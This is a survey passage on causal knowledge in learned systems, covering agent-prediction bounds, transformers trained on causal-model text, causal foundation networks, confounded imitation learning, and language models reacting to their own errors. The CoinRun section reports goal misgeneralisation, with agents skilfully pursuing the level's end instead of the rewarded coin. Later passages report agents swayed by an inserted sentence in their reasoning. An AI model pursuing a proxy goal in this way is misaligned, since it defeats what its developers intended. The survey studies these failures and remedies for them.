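Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on the average regret δ̄ over the goals used for testing. One case of his bound on the average error, leaving out a term of order 1/n, is

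1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄.

Unlike the original bound, this one does not approach zero as the goals become longer. With an average regret of 2%, it stays above 0.03. An agent can have a low average regret and still fail on every goal that involves one particular transition, in which case its policy may contain no information about that transition. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities do not in general determine counterfactuals, such as which state would have followed if the agent had acted differently. He also shows that when the agent sees only part of the state, its memory must distinguish histories that call for different predictions, but only if the tests depend on the difference.

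### Predicting an agent after a shift

The recovery theorems use an agent's behaviour under a very large number of shifts. A developer normally has records from only one or a few environments and wants to predict what the agent will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much such records reveal. They assume that the agent acts as if it maximises expected utility in some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer knows these effects but not the model.

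In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise the chance of a good outcome. Blood pressure, Z, is 1 for 40% of patients. The developer then wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Two causal models fit the training data perfectly:

| | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
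| Z fixed at 1, model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Z fixed at 1, model B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In training, the system chooses treatment 1 whether it has learned model A or model B. After the shift, it will still choose treatment 1 if it has learned A, but will choose treatment 0 if it has learned B.

We can find the range of possible success rates by dividing the patients into two groups. The 40% who already had Z = 1 are unaffected by the second drug. Treatment 1 gives a good outcome in all of them and treatment 0 in half, so they contribute 0.4 to treatment 1's success rate and 0.2 to treatment 0's. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond with Z fixed at 1. Treatment 1's success rate is therefore between 0.4 and 1.0, and treatment 0's is between 0.2 and 0.8. Treatment 1's success rate could be anywhere from 0.4 lower than treatment 0's to 0.8 higher.

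This reasoning gives the general bound for an agent that receives no other information about the patient. If a shift fixes Z at z, the observer can be sure that the agent will not choose decision d\* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, Y = 1) > P_d\*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d\*(z),

where P_d is the distribution in training under decision d. The left side is the lowest success rate that d could have after the shift, and the right side is the highest that d\* could have. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had Z = 1, and that they contributed 0.8 to the success rate of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. Treatment 1 would then succeed at least 80% of the time and treatment 0 at most 30%, so the developer could predict the system's choice. Behaviour is easiest to predict when the shift makes common training conditions universal.

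Bellot and colleagues show that observing an agent's behaviour in more training environments narrows these ranges. If the agent knows that a mechanism has changed but nobody specifies how, its behaviour in the original environment does not rule out any decision. Partial information about the shift may not rule one out either. If the developer knows only that the share of patients with Z = 1 has risen from 40% to 90%, Bellot and colleagues' bound still allows treatment 1 to be up to 0.55 worse or up to 1 better.

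The ranges also widen if the agent pursues a goal that is only correlated with the recorded outcome. Suppose a good recorded outcome also counts as good by the agent's standard at least 90% of the time. In the original example, treatment 1 could then be worse by up to 0.64 or better by up to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's goal relates to the recorded outcome, the records don't limit what the agent might prefer after the shift.

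## Networks trained on descriptions and simulations of interventions

The recovery theorems concern agents that are already robust, so they do not show whether ordinary training gives a network any causal knowledge. Pearl's 2018 argument implied that training on passive data could not. Several research groups have tested this with data generated from SCMs they wrote themselves, so they know the right answer to every causal question. Some of their networks learn from text about interventions, while others take a whole dataset as input and learn to predict the result of a simulated intervention.

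### Counterfactual questions about 59,049 causal models

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on text in a made-up language about small SCMs. Each SCM has four variables in a fixed order. Each variable is a weighted sum of the earlier ones plus a constant and Gaussian noise:

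Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ, summing over i < j.

Each of the six weights and four constants is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 SCMs. A weight of 0 means there is no arrow.

The text consists of two kinds of string, both of which identify the SCM by a four-letter code. A data string lists up to two interventions and one noisy sample of the variables under them. An inference string gives one or two observed values and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation of each variable. For 1,000 randomly chosen SCMs, the network received only data strings. The network had 12 layers and was trained to predict the next word or number for 300 rounds of about 1.2 million strings each.

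Suppose one of these 1,000 SCMs has V₂ = V₁ + 1 + U₂. A question gives the observed values V₁ = 2 and V₂ = 5, and asks what V₂ would have been if V₁ had been −1. The noise U₂ must have been 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, so the answer is −1 + 1 + 2 = 2. In data strings where V₁ is fixed at −1, V₂ is close to 0, so a network that only reproduced values from those strings would be wrong by about 2. Butkus and Kriegeskorte drew the observed values uniformly from −5 to 5, so many questions imply much larger noise than the data strings contain.

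On SCMs for which the network had read no counterfactual examples, its predicted means were off by 0.016 on average. Always giving the average answer would give an error of 2.237. The network's error was about the same (0.017) on SCMs for which it had read both kinds of string, and the smallest step between the numbers it can output is 0.1. These figures come from a short version of the study. The longer NeurIPS version, by Butkus and Kriegeskorte, reports the same kind of generalisation, and Butkus (2025) describes the network's performance on the 1,000 SCMs as near-optimal. The network could not have memorised these answers, so it must have learned each SCM from the data strings and combined it with a method of inference learned from the other SCMs.

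### Passive data that record interventions

This result refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict passive data must stay at the level of association. It does not conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the data strings record interventions. The task was easier than many real ones because the SCMs shared one order of variables and had no hidden common causes. A learner given both facts could find the weights from observational data alone by regressing each variable on the earlier ones.

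The data strings alone do not determine the answers to the counterfactual questions. An SCM could instead set V₂ = V₁ + 1 + U₂ if V₁ is positive and V₂ = V₁ + 1 − U₂ otherwise. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, this SCM would produce the same distribution of data strings as the one in the example, but the answer to the question would be −1 + 1 − 2 = −2 instead of 2. The network could learn that 2 was right only from the worked answers for the other 58,049 SCMs, which all add noise in the same way. It therefore learned counterfactual inference from demonstrations and applied it to new systems, and the experiment gives no reason to think that it could have worked out the method without those answers.

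Butkus and Kriegeskorte point out that ordinary text contains both descriptions of interventions and reasoning about their effects. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Alice drinks from a bottle, shrinks, and then reasons about what will happen if she eats a cake. However, the network was trained on about 3,000 accurate samples from each of the 1,000 SCMs, and few books describe a single system so thoroughly. Butkus lists as open questions whether the results extend to real language models and to more complex causal structures.

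### Reading and editing the network's causal model

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also tested whether the network represents the SCM internally. They trained linear decoders to predict each weight or constant from the network's activations just after it has read the SCM's code. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. From the sixth layer on, the decoders recovered the first constant, w₁₁, almost perfectly. At the best layer for each, accuracy was 76% for w₁₂ but only 50% for w₄₄. Since the network's answers were nearly perfect, it must either store the information the decoders missed in a form that linear decoders read poorly or compute it later. The longer study also used nonlinear decoders.

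A decoder can find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Butkus and Kriegeskorte adjusted the third-layer activations until the decoder's estimate of w₁₂ changed from 0 to 1, equivalent to adding an arrow from V₁ to V₂. The network's answers then became correct for the altered SCM. This is much better evidence than decoding alone that the network uses the information, though the short version of the paper illustrates it with a single question, and the third-layer decoder was right about w₁₂ only 40% of the time.

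Looking for causal structure in a network's weights without such a test can mislead. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) reports several early findings, each of which proved less robust on further testing. In a forecasting network trained only to predict the next step of several time series, the product of two weight matrices seemed to show which series helped to predict which others. Early experiments suggested that this happened in several types of network and that interventional data made it stronger, with p < 10⁻⁵ across twelve configurations.

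### Learning rules from short chains

The network of Butkus and Kriegeskorte can answer questions only about SCMs whose codes appeared in its training data. Other researchers describe the system in the input instead. In *Counterfactual Reasoning*, the input contains examples from a linear regression task, and the network must infer an unobserved quantity that the examples share and carry over the noise from a factual observation. If the rule is y = βx + u, the answer for a new value x′ is y + β(x′ − x). Transformers learned to do this, and they did better with more layers and more diverse training data. The study also found that some attention heads, which are components that copy information between positions in the input, specialise in recovering the noise.

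In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024), Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues trained a 67-million-parameter network on 175,000 short examples of transitivity, the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Each example lists the arrows of a causal graph in words, asks whether one variable causes another, and gives the answer. The rule can fail when effects cancel exactly, as when B = A and C = B − A, so Vashishtha and colleagues assume this never happens.

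All training graphs were chains of three to six variables. One version of the training data contained only forward chains, and another also included chains with some arrows randomly reversed. The table gives the share of correct answers on harder graphs, where guessing would score 0.50. The chains in the first two rows have some reversed arrows, and their arrows are listed in random order.

| Test graphs | Trained on forward chains | Trained on mixed chains | GPT-4 without examples |
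|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 6 variables | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Chains of 9 variables | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Branching graphs of 5 variables | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Branching graphs of 12 variables | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

In a forward chain, a variable causes exactly the variables mentioned after it. A network can therefore get every training answer right by checking which name comes first, but this shortcut fails once some arrows are reversed. Adding reversed arrows to the training data helps for the same reason that an extra environment helped with the coloured digits. Accuracy still falls as the graphs grow, so the network learned something less reliable than the general rule.

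d-separation was harder. A network trained from scratch on examples of it scored 0.70 on branching graphs of five variables but only 0.52 on graphs of twelve. GPT-4 scored 0.53 and 0.52. Fine-tuning a version of the language model Llama with 8 billion parameters worked better, raising its scores from 0.47 to 0.80 and from 0.48 to 0.67, and it also improved Llama's results on two benchmarks of causal questions. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned transitivity from similar demonstrations in web text, but they did not test this.

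### Pre-training on simulated interventions

An analyst usually has a table of data and no list of arrows. Prior-data fitted networks are transformers that take a whole dataset as input and predict an outcome for a new case. To train one for causal questions, researchers repeat four steps:

1. Draw an SCM at random from a large family, called the prior.
2. Generate an observational dataset D from it.
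3. Intervene on the treatment in the same SCM, and record the outcome y for a new case with features x.
4. Give the network D, x and the treatment t, and adjust its parameters to increase the probability it assigns to y.

The lowest average loss comes from weighting the prediction of every SCM S by the probability of S given the data:

P(y | do(t), x, D) = Σ_S P(y | do(t), x, S) P(S | D).

The network learns to approximate this sum without ever computing it. It can then estimate effects from a new dataset without further training.

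Four such networks differ mainly in the SCMs used to simulate their training data. *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) simulates only systems where every confounder is recorded. It takes columns from real or synthetic tables as patient features, uses two other columns as the average outcomes with and without treatment, and assigns treatment by a random function of the features. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a wide variety of causal graphs and does not assume that every confounder is recorded. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalFM, which requires the user to choose a setting where the effect is identifiable. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, 2026) presents TabPFN-CFM, which predicts the graph as well as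 outcomes and answers counterfactual questions.

| Network | Simulated systems | What the user assumes |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | All confounders recorded | No hidden confounder |
| Do-PFN | Many graphs | The real system resembles the simulations |
| CausalFM | One setting: adjustment, front-door or instrument | The chosen setting is correct |
| TabPFN-CFM | Many graphs, including hidden common causes | As for Do-PFN; supplying a graph is optional |

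An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment, such as random assignment in a trial where some patients do not comply. For problems with an instrument, CausalFM also assumes that the treatment and the hidden confounder contribute additively to the outcome.

### Benchmark results

The usual score is the root mean squared error of the estimated effects for individual cases, so lower is better. Calculating it requires knowing every true effect, which is possible only if researchers simulate at least the outcomes. Across 310 such datasets, CausalPFN had an average rank of 2.30 among 12 methods, compared with 3.57 for the runner-up. Its error on the IHDP benchmark was 0.58, and the next best method's was 1.73. On ACIC 2016, its error was 0.92, higher than the best specialised method's 0.60.

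Balazadeh and colleagues also tested TabPFN, a network built for ordinary prediction. Without any causal training, it scored 0.95 on IHDP and 0.54 on ACIC. When every confounder is recorded, P(y | do(t), x) equals P(y | t, x), so estimating an effect becomes a prediction problem, and good scores on these benchmarks are mostly evidence of good regression. Further training on CausalPFN's simulations improved TabPFN on all four datasets, most of all on one job-training dataset, where its error fell by a fifth.

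Settings with hidden confounders are a better test of causal knowledge. Ma and colleagues report the following errors:

| Setting | CausalFM | Do-PFN | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confounders recorded | 0.515 | 0.586 | 0.563 |
| Instrument with two values | 0.422 | 0.523 | 0.427 |
| Continuous instrument | 0.579 | 0.675 | 0.516 |
| Front-door | 0.847 | 1.274 | 0.889 |

The scores have standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.38 across datasets, much larger than the differences between CausalFM and the specialised methods. CausalFM's advantage over Do-PFN in the front-door setting is larger. But CausalFM's simulations all have the front-door structure, so much of this advantage may come from being given the right assumption.

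Zhu and colleagues tested TabPFN-CFM on simulated systems whose mechanisms had a different mathematical form from those in training. Its mean squared error in predicting outcomes under intervention was 0.765, compared with 0.966 for Do-PFN and 0.885 for the best other method. Giving TabPFN-CFM the true causal graph lowered its error to 0.739. But on data about law school admissions, Do-PFN did slightly better, at 0.900 against 0.904. The "true" outcomes in that test come from an assumed causal graph rather than from measurements of real interventions.

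TabPFN-CFM also ranked true arrows above absent ones 89% of the time, against 69% for the PC algorithm. This is consistent with the limits on finding a graph from observational data, because the network can use regularities in the simulated mechanisms, such as how noise enters them, to choose between Markov equivalent graphs. Those regularities may not hold elsewhere. Even in a simple linear example with four variables, the network gave a probability of 46% to an arrow that did not exist.

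### When the effect is not identifiable

Without data on severity, the first hospital's records (recovery rates of 0.58 with treatment and 0.72 without) fit both a model in which the treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points and one in which the treatment lowers it by fourteen.

If the prior contains only these two models, with equal probability, a correct network should keep giving each a probability of one half, however many records it is given, because the records fit both equally well. Averaged over the two models, the effect would be a loss of two percentage points, which is wrong under both. If the prior instead gave the first model a probability of 90%, the average would be a gain of 7.6 points, so the researchers' choice of simulations would have decided whether the treatment appeared to help or harm.

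The form of the output also affects whether uncertainty about the recovery rate is visible. Do-PFN predicts the outcome of an intervention. With the equal prior, the correct prediction for a treated patient is a 64% chance of recovery, and a network that put all its probability on a rate of 0.64 would make the same prediction. CausalPFN outputs a distribution over the average outcome, and a network of that type could show two peaks, at 0.58 and 0.70. But CausalPFN's training excludes hidden confounders, so given these records, its estimates should narrow around 0.58 and 0.72 as patients are added, even if the treatment helps.

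A prior that allowed every kind of hidden confounding would give a wide range of possible effects. Treated patients who recovered make up 29% of all patients, and we do not know how the untreated half would have responded to treatment, so the recovery rate if everyone were treated could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.79. The same reasoning gives 0.36 to 0.86 if nobody were treated, so the effect lies between −0.57 and +0.43. With more records, we could estimate these limits more precisely, but they would not move closer together.

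Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average of the ideal output converges to the true value for almost every SCM drawn from the prior if and only if the prior is identifiable. A prior is identifiable if any two SCMs in it that generate the same observational distribution also imply the same effect. The proof groups SCMs by the observational distribution they generate. Enough data will determine the right group but cannot distinguish between its members, so the estimate is reliable only if all the members imply the same effect.

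Ma and colleagues prove a related theorem and use it to criticise Do-PFN. If the effect is identifiable in the user's setting, a prior that also includes SCMs violating the setting's assumptions will generally give the wrong answer, even with unlimited data. They conclude that the user should establish identifiability first and leave only the estimation to the network. This is good advice when the user has strong reasons to accept the assumptions. Otherwise, the output should be wide to reflect the uncertainty, which removing the violating SCMs from the prior would only hide. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) acknowledge in *Causal Foundation Models* that the absence of hidden confounders is untestable in practice.

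### Systems unlike the simulations

These networks learn by ERM, and each training example is a simulated dataset paired with an intervention. Applying a network to a real system unlike the simulated ones is therefore a distribution shift, and the convergence theorem covers only SCMs drawn from the prior. To test performance outside the prior, Balazadeh and colleagues trained networks on systems with either wave-shaped or polynomial mechanisms and tested each network on both kinds. On the kind used in training, the networks' intervals were wide enough (90% intervals, for example, contained the true effect at least about 90% of the time). On the other kind, the intervals were much too narrow, so the networks were severely overconfident.

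Their remedy adjusts the width of the intervals by checking how often the outcomes recorded in the user's own data fall inside the network's intervals for the average outcome. Recorded outcomes vary for reasons that those intervals don't cover, so this check tends to make the intervals wider than necessary. The adjustment removed the overconfidence in the tests, but the argument that it never leaves the intervals too narrow is based on a pattern in those experiments.

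Balazadeh and colleagues used data from five real marketing trials to test whether CausalPFN could identify the customers who would respond most to an advertisement. On samples of up to about 64,000 customers, it had the best average score, 0.952 against 0.944 for the runner-up, but it did worse on the full tables, which have around a million rows. Because the trials assigned advertisements at random, they do not test how the network handles confounding.

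Adjusting the intervals cannot reveal a hidden confounder either. In the hospital without severity records, forecasts of 0.58 for treated patients and 0.72 for untreated ones match the recorded outcomes exactly, so they would pass a check against those outcomes even though the treatment helps.

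## Agents trained on confounded demonstrations and rewards

Unlike a network that only forecasts the results of a treatment, an agent chooses its own actions. Developers often train agents to imitate an expert's recorded actions (imitation learning) or reward them for success (reinforcement learning), and confounding can affect both methods. The expert may have used information that the records omit, and the reward may have coincided with something that did not cause it.

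### An imitator's own actions

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records do not include the arrangement itself.

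The model forecasts the expert's games correctly. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 until the expert acts. Once the expert opens the left box, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize on left | left) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

Suppose the model plays in the expert's place. It has no information favouring either box, so it picks one at random, say the left. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, the formula gives probability 1 that the prize is on the left. It would have given the same probability for the box on the right if the model had picked that one.

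The arrangement is a common cause of the expert's action and the outcome. When the model chooses at random, the arrangement no longer influences the action, so the correct calculation uses do(left). Opening a box does not move the prize, so P(prize on left | do(left)) is still 1/2. The adjustment formula then gives

P(finds prize | do(left)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. It cannot happen if the model observes the arrangement before acting, because its action then adds no information.

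In longer tasks the mistake can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know the best arm pulls arm 3 and treats the pull as the expert's. This multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, rather than arm 1, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm pays nothing, the odds should fall to a third of their previous value (0.25/0.75), but the imitator applies both factors and doubles them. Even a losing pull makes it more likely to choose the same arm again.

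In two of three simulated runs of 20 pulls, this imitator settled on a wrong arm. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it learned only from the payouts, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly pulling the best arm.

Language models also condition on their own output. A waiter who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually read the menu, so the sentence is evidence of what the menu contains. If a model produces the same sentence as a guess, it is not evidence, but a model using ordinary next-word prediction conditions on it as if the waiter had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when other observations reveal what the expert knew, for instance if the prompt includes the menu.

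### Asking the expert during training

Their remedy, counterfactual teaching, has four steps:

1. Draw an arrangement at random and show it to the expert but not to the agent.
2. Let the agent assign a probability to each action and draw its own action from those probabilities.
3. Let the environment respond to the agent's action.
4. Ask the expert what the right action would have been, and adjust the agent to give that action a higher probability.

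Suppose the agent picks the left box and has to choose again before looking inside. The expert names the left box in only half of such games, so the agent learns to give it a probability of 1/2. In recordings of the expert, by contrast, the expert would always choose left again after first choosing left.

DAgger, an older method, also asks an expert to label the situations that a learner reaches. It is meant to correct the small errors that carry a learner into situations absent from the demonstrations, so a learner that predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from it. But Ortega and colleagues argue that if the expert has information that the learner can't see, the learner needs the expert's answers however much data it has.

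Counterfactual teaching is impossible with a fixed set of recordings. If the agent picks the right-hand box where the recorded expert picked the left, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the right-hand box can't be substituted, because the prize was probably in a different place. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes some progress by separating hidden factors that the expert could observe from those the expert could not. Its methods use the earlier part of an episode to infer the factors the expert observed, and come with guarantees on how far the imitator falls short of the expert.

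### The brake light

Imitation can also fail when the records include everything the expert used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy trained on images that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on its view of the road, and drives well.

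The light predicts braking very well in the recordings. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes five times, for many frames each time. A policy that brakes whenever the light is already on is wrong only on the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, so it is right 99% of the time. On the road, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave some of them the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions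 more accurately than the other networks but played worse.

They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic video game, in which Wang and colleagues compared driving policies with and without the car's recent path as an input.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

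A developer who chose between these policies by their accuracy on recordings would choose the worse driver.

To correct this, de Haan and colleagues train one network to imitate the expert under every possible assumption about which inputs are causes. During training, they hide a random subset of the inputs and give the network a list of the hidden ones. They then run the network on the driving task or game with different subsets hidden and record the total reward. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, so they use linear regression to estimate how much each input raises or lowers the reward. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets.

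This procedure found the correct causes in the two control tasks. After tens of episodes using rewards, it performed nearly as well as networks without the misleading input, whereas a rival method needed about 1,500 episodes on one of the tasks. In the Atari games, the procedure worked when it tried out policies but not when it asked the expert. It also needs inputs that separate causes from other variables, and its results were worse when de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one control task.

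Later methods require less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading variable is the previous action, which lets it correct for that variable using only recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the system's starting state to find misleading inputs, and proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never removes an input that influences the expert.

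*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes the problem as an ongoing risk. Its examples include robots whose actions depend on the camera's viewpoint instead of the instruction, and models that barely respond when the wording of an instruction changes. Each case has needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another case. Some researchers reject the causal explanation and blame the shift in inputs that a policy's own actions produce. The two accounts are compatible, since the brake light misleads the policy only once the policy's own braking controls the light.

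### Learning to experiment from recordings

In the two-box example, the expert knew something the imitator could not observe. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the expert starts out ignorant and has to experiment. Its choices therefore depend only on information in the records, and an imitator can learn from them without making the two-box error.

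Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict an expert's actions. Each episode used a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert spent five steps intervening on each variable in turn. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention given what it had found. In all 1,277 training graphs, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, but in the test graphs it was the main influence.

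The agent ran its own experiments on the test graphs, discovered the new link and came close to the optimal reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler strategies. One of these repeated the earlier intervention that had produced the highest value of E, and another chose the variable most correlated with E. In a version with ten variables, the agent also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

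This success depended on the agents being able to intervene at test time. Agents that could only observe the variables before choosing did much worse, and agents that could not observe them did worse still. Generalisation was also weaker with 428 training graphs and quite poor with 195. Agents trained on linear systems still earned over 75% of the optimal reward on nonlinear ones.

A second set of tasks used objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these attributes, but had to find out which attribute mattered by changing objects and seeing what earned a reward. During training it also had to predict short explanations, such as that the object was correct because its shape was unique. Agents trained without these explanations learned the task much less well.

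Explanations helped even when the training data were wholly confounded. In one version, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. When a test separated the three properties, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about another property chose the object that was unique in that property. The explanations supplied causal information that the actions and rewards lacked, so this result is consistent with the limits on learning from observational data.

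Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three properties ever earned a reward. Chinchilla could experiment and choose correctly in a new game where the third property, texture, mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did much worse in one condition where the example expert stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, because those examples never showed anyone testing texture. Lampinen and colleagues had also chosen each prompt from ten candidates, keeping the one that worked best on the two familiar properties, so the result is evidence of what the model could do with a good prompt rather than of its usual behaviour.

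### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning agents choose their own actions during training, but they can still fail to distinguish the cause of a reward from things that accompany it. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

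Touching the coin causes the reward, but in training the agent touched the coin exactly when it reached the end of the level. The rewards therefore fitted the goal of reaching the end as well as the goal of touching the coin. The agent could not move the coin to test which goal was rewarded. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent still used its skills to pursue the wrong goal, reaching the end. They call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

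Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested each policy on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Policy | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right, ignoring the coin | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

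The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than a policy that ignored the coin, and the difference may come entirely from avoiding obstacles. ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong's company, compares images from the new levels with those from the training levels and proposes two possible goals. A person can then choose between the goals by looking at two pictures, which supplies the missing causal information.

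Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned. They made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent kept going through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. It had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. By contrast, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

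In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Agents trained in a maze where the goal was always a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because the training rewards never determined whether colour or shape mattered.

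Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze with cheese near one corner, however, agents kept relying on the cheese's location until Langosco and colleagues spread it over a fairly large area. Developers also have to know which variable to vary. This is easy when the variable is a coin's position but may be hard in a more complicated task.

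### Language models and their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models respond to errors in their own earlier output. The models received a list of words, each with a number. At every turn they had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured whether the models added correctly at turn 100, starting from whatever total they had.

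The more errors the history contained, the more often the models made new ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them worse. In ordinary text, a wrong total is evidence that the writer is bad at arithmetic and will make more mistakes, even though it is no evidence about the numbers in the list. Sinha and colleagues similarly attribute the effect to training models to produce the most likely continuation. This fits the account of self-delusion, although the experiment did not directly test for hidden causes.

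Versions of the Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at the task instead of producing likely text, or that the models may work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that do not reason first, so reinforcement learning may not fully explain the difference.

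An agent's reasoning can also be a source of error. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning about a move in a grid and added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. The agent switched to that move in every case where it had given its final choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. The added sentence contained no evidence for the move. This is still different from the two-box error, because an agent should normally act on its own reasoning.

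Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a tendency to copy past actions similar to the one in the slot-machine simulation. They gave Gemma2 models a game with ten buttons and a history in which one button had been pressed many times. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the model with 27 billion parameters did so 14% of the time. The larger model instead settled too early on the best button it had tried.

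These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the figures don't indicate how often current agents make such errors. They do suggest that the two problems need different remedies, since using a larger model stopped the copying of actions but did not stop past errors from affecting arithmetic.

### What training by interaction changes

Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma2 models by reinforcement learning on games the models played themselves. The share of choices that copied the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35% when the history contained at most ten repetitions, but stayed high when there were many. A model trained to imitate a standard algorithm, using 32,000 of its games, did about as well as the algorithm. The algorithm chooses buttons only from the payouts so far, so the expert had no hidden information, as in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues.

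*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that an agent trained only on expert actions never observes what happens after any other action, so it has little chance to learn how to recover from a mistake. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a student model starts a software task and an expert model takes over partway through. This produces examples of how to continue from situations the student created.

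*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) analyses on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a whole response and a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given to the student's words. This resembles counterfactual teaching, except that the expert with the boxes knew where the prize was, while a teacher model may know no more about the situation than the student. If the teacher treats the student's guesses as evidence, the student can learn to do the same.

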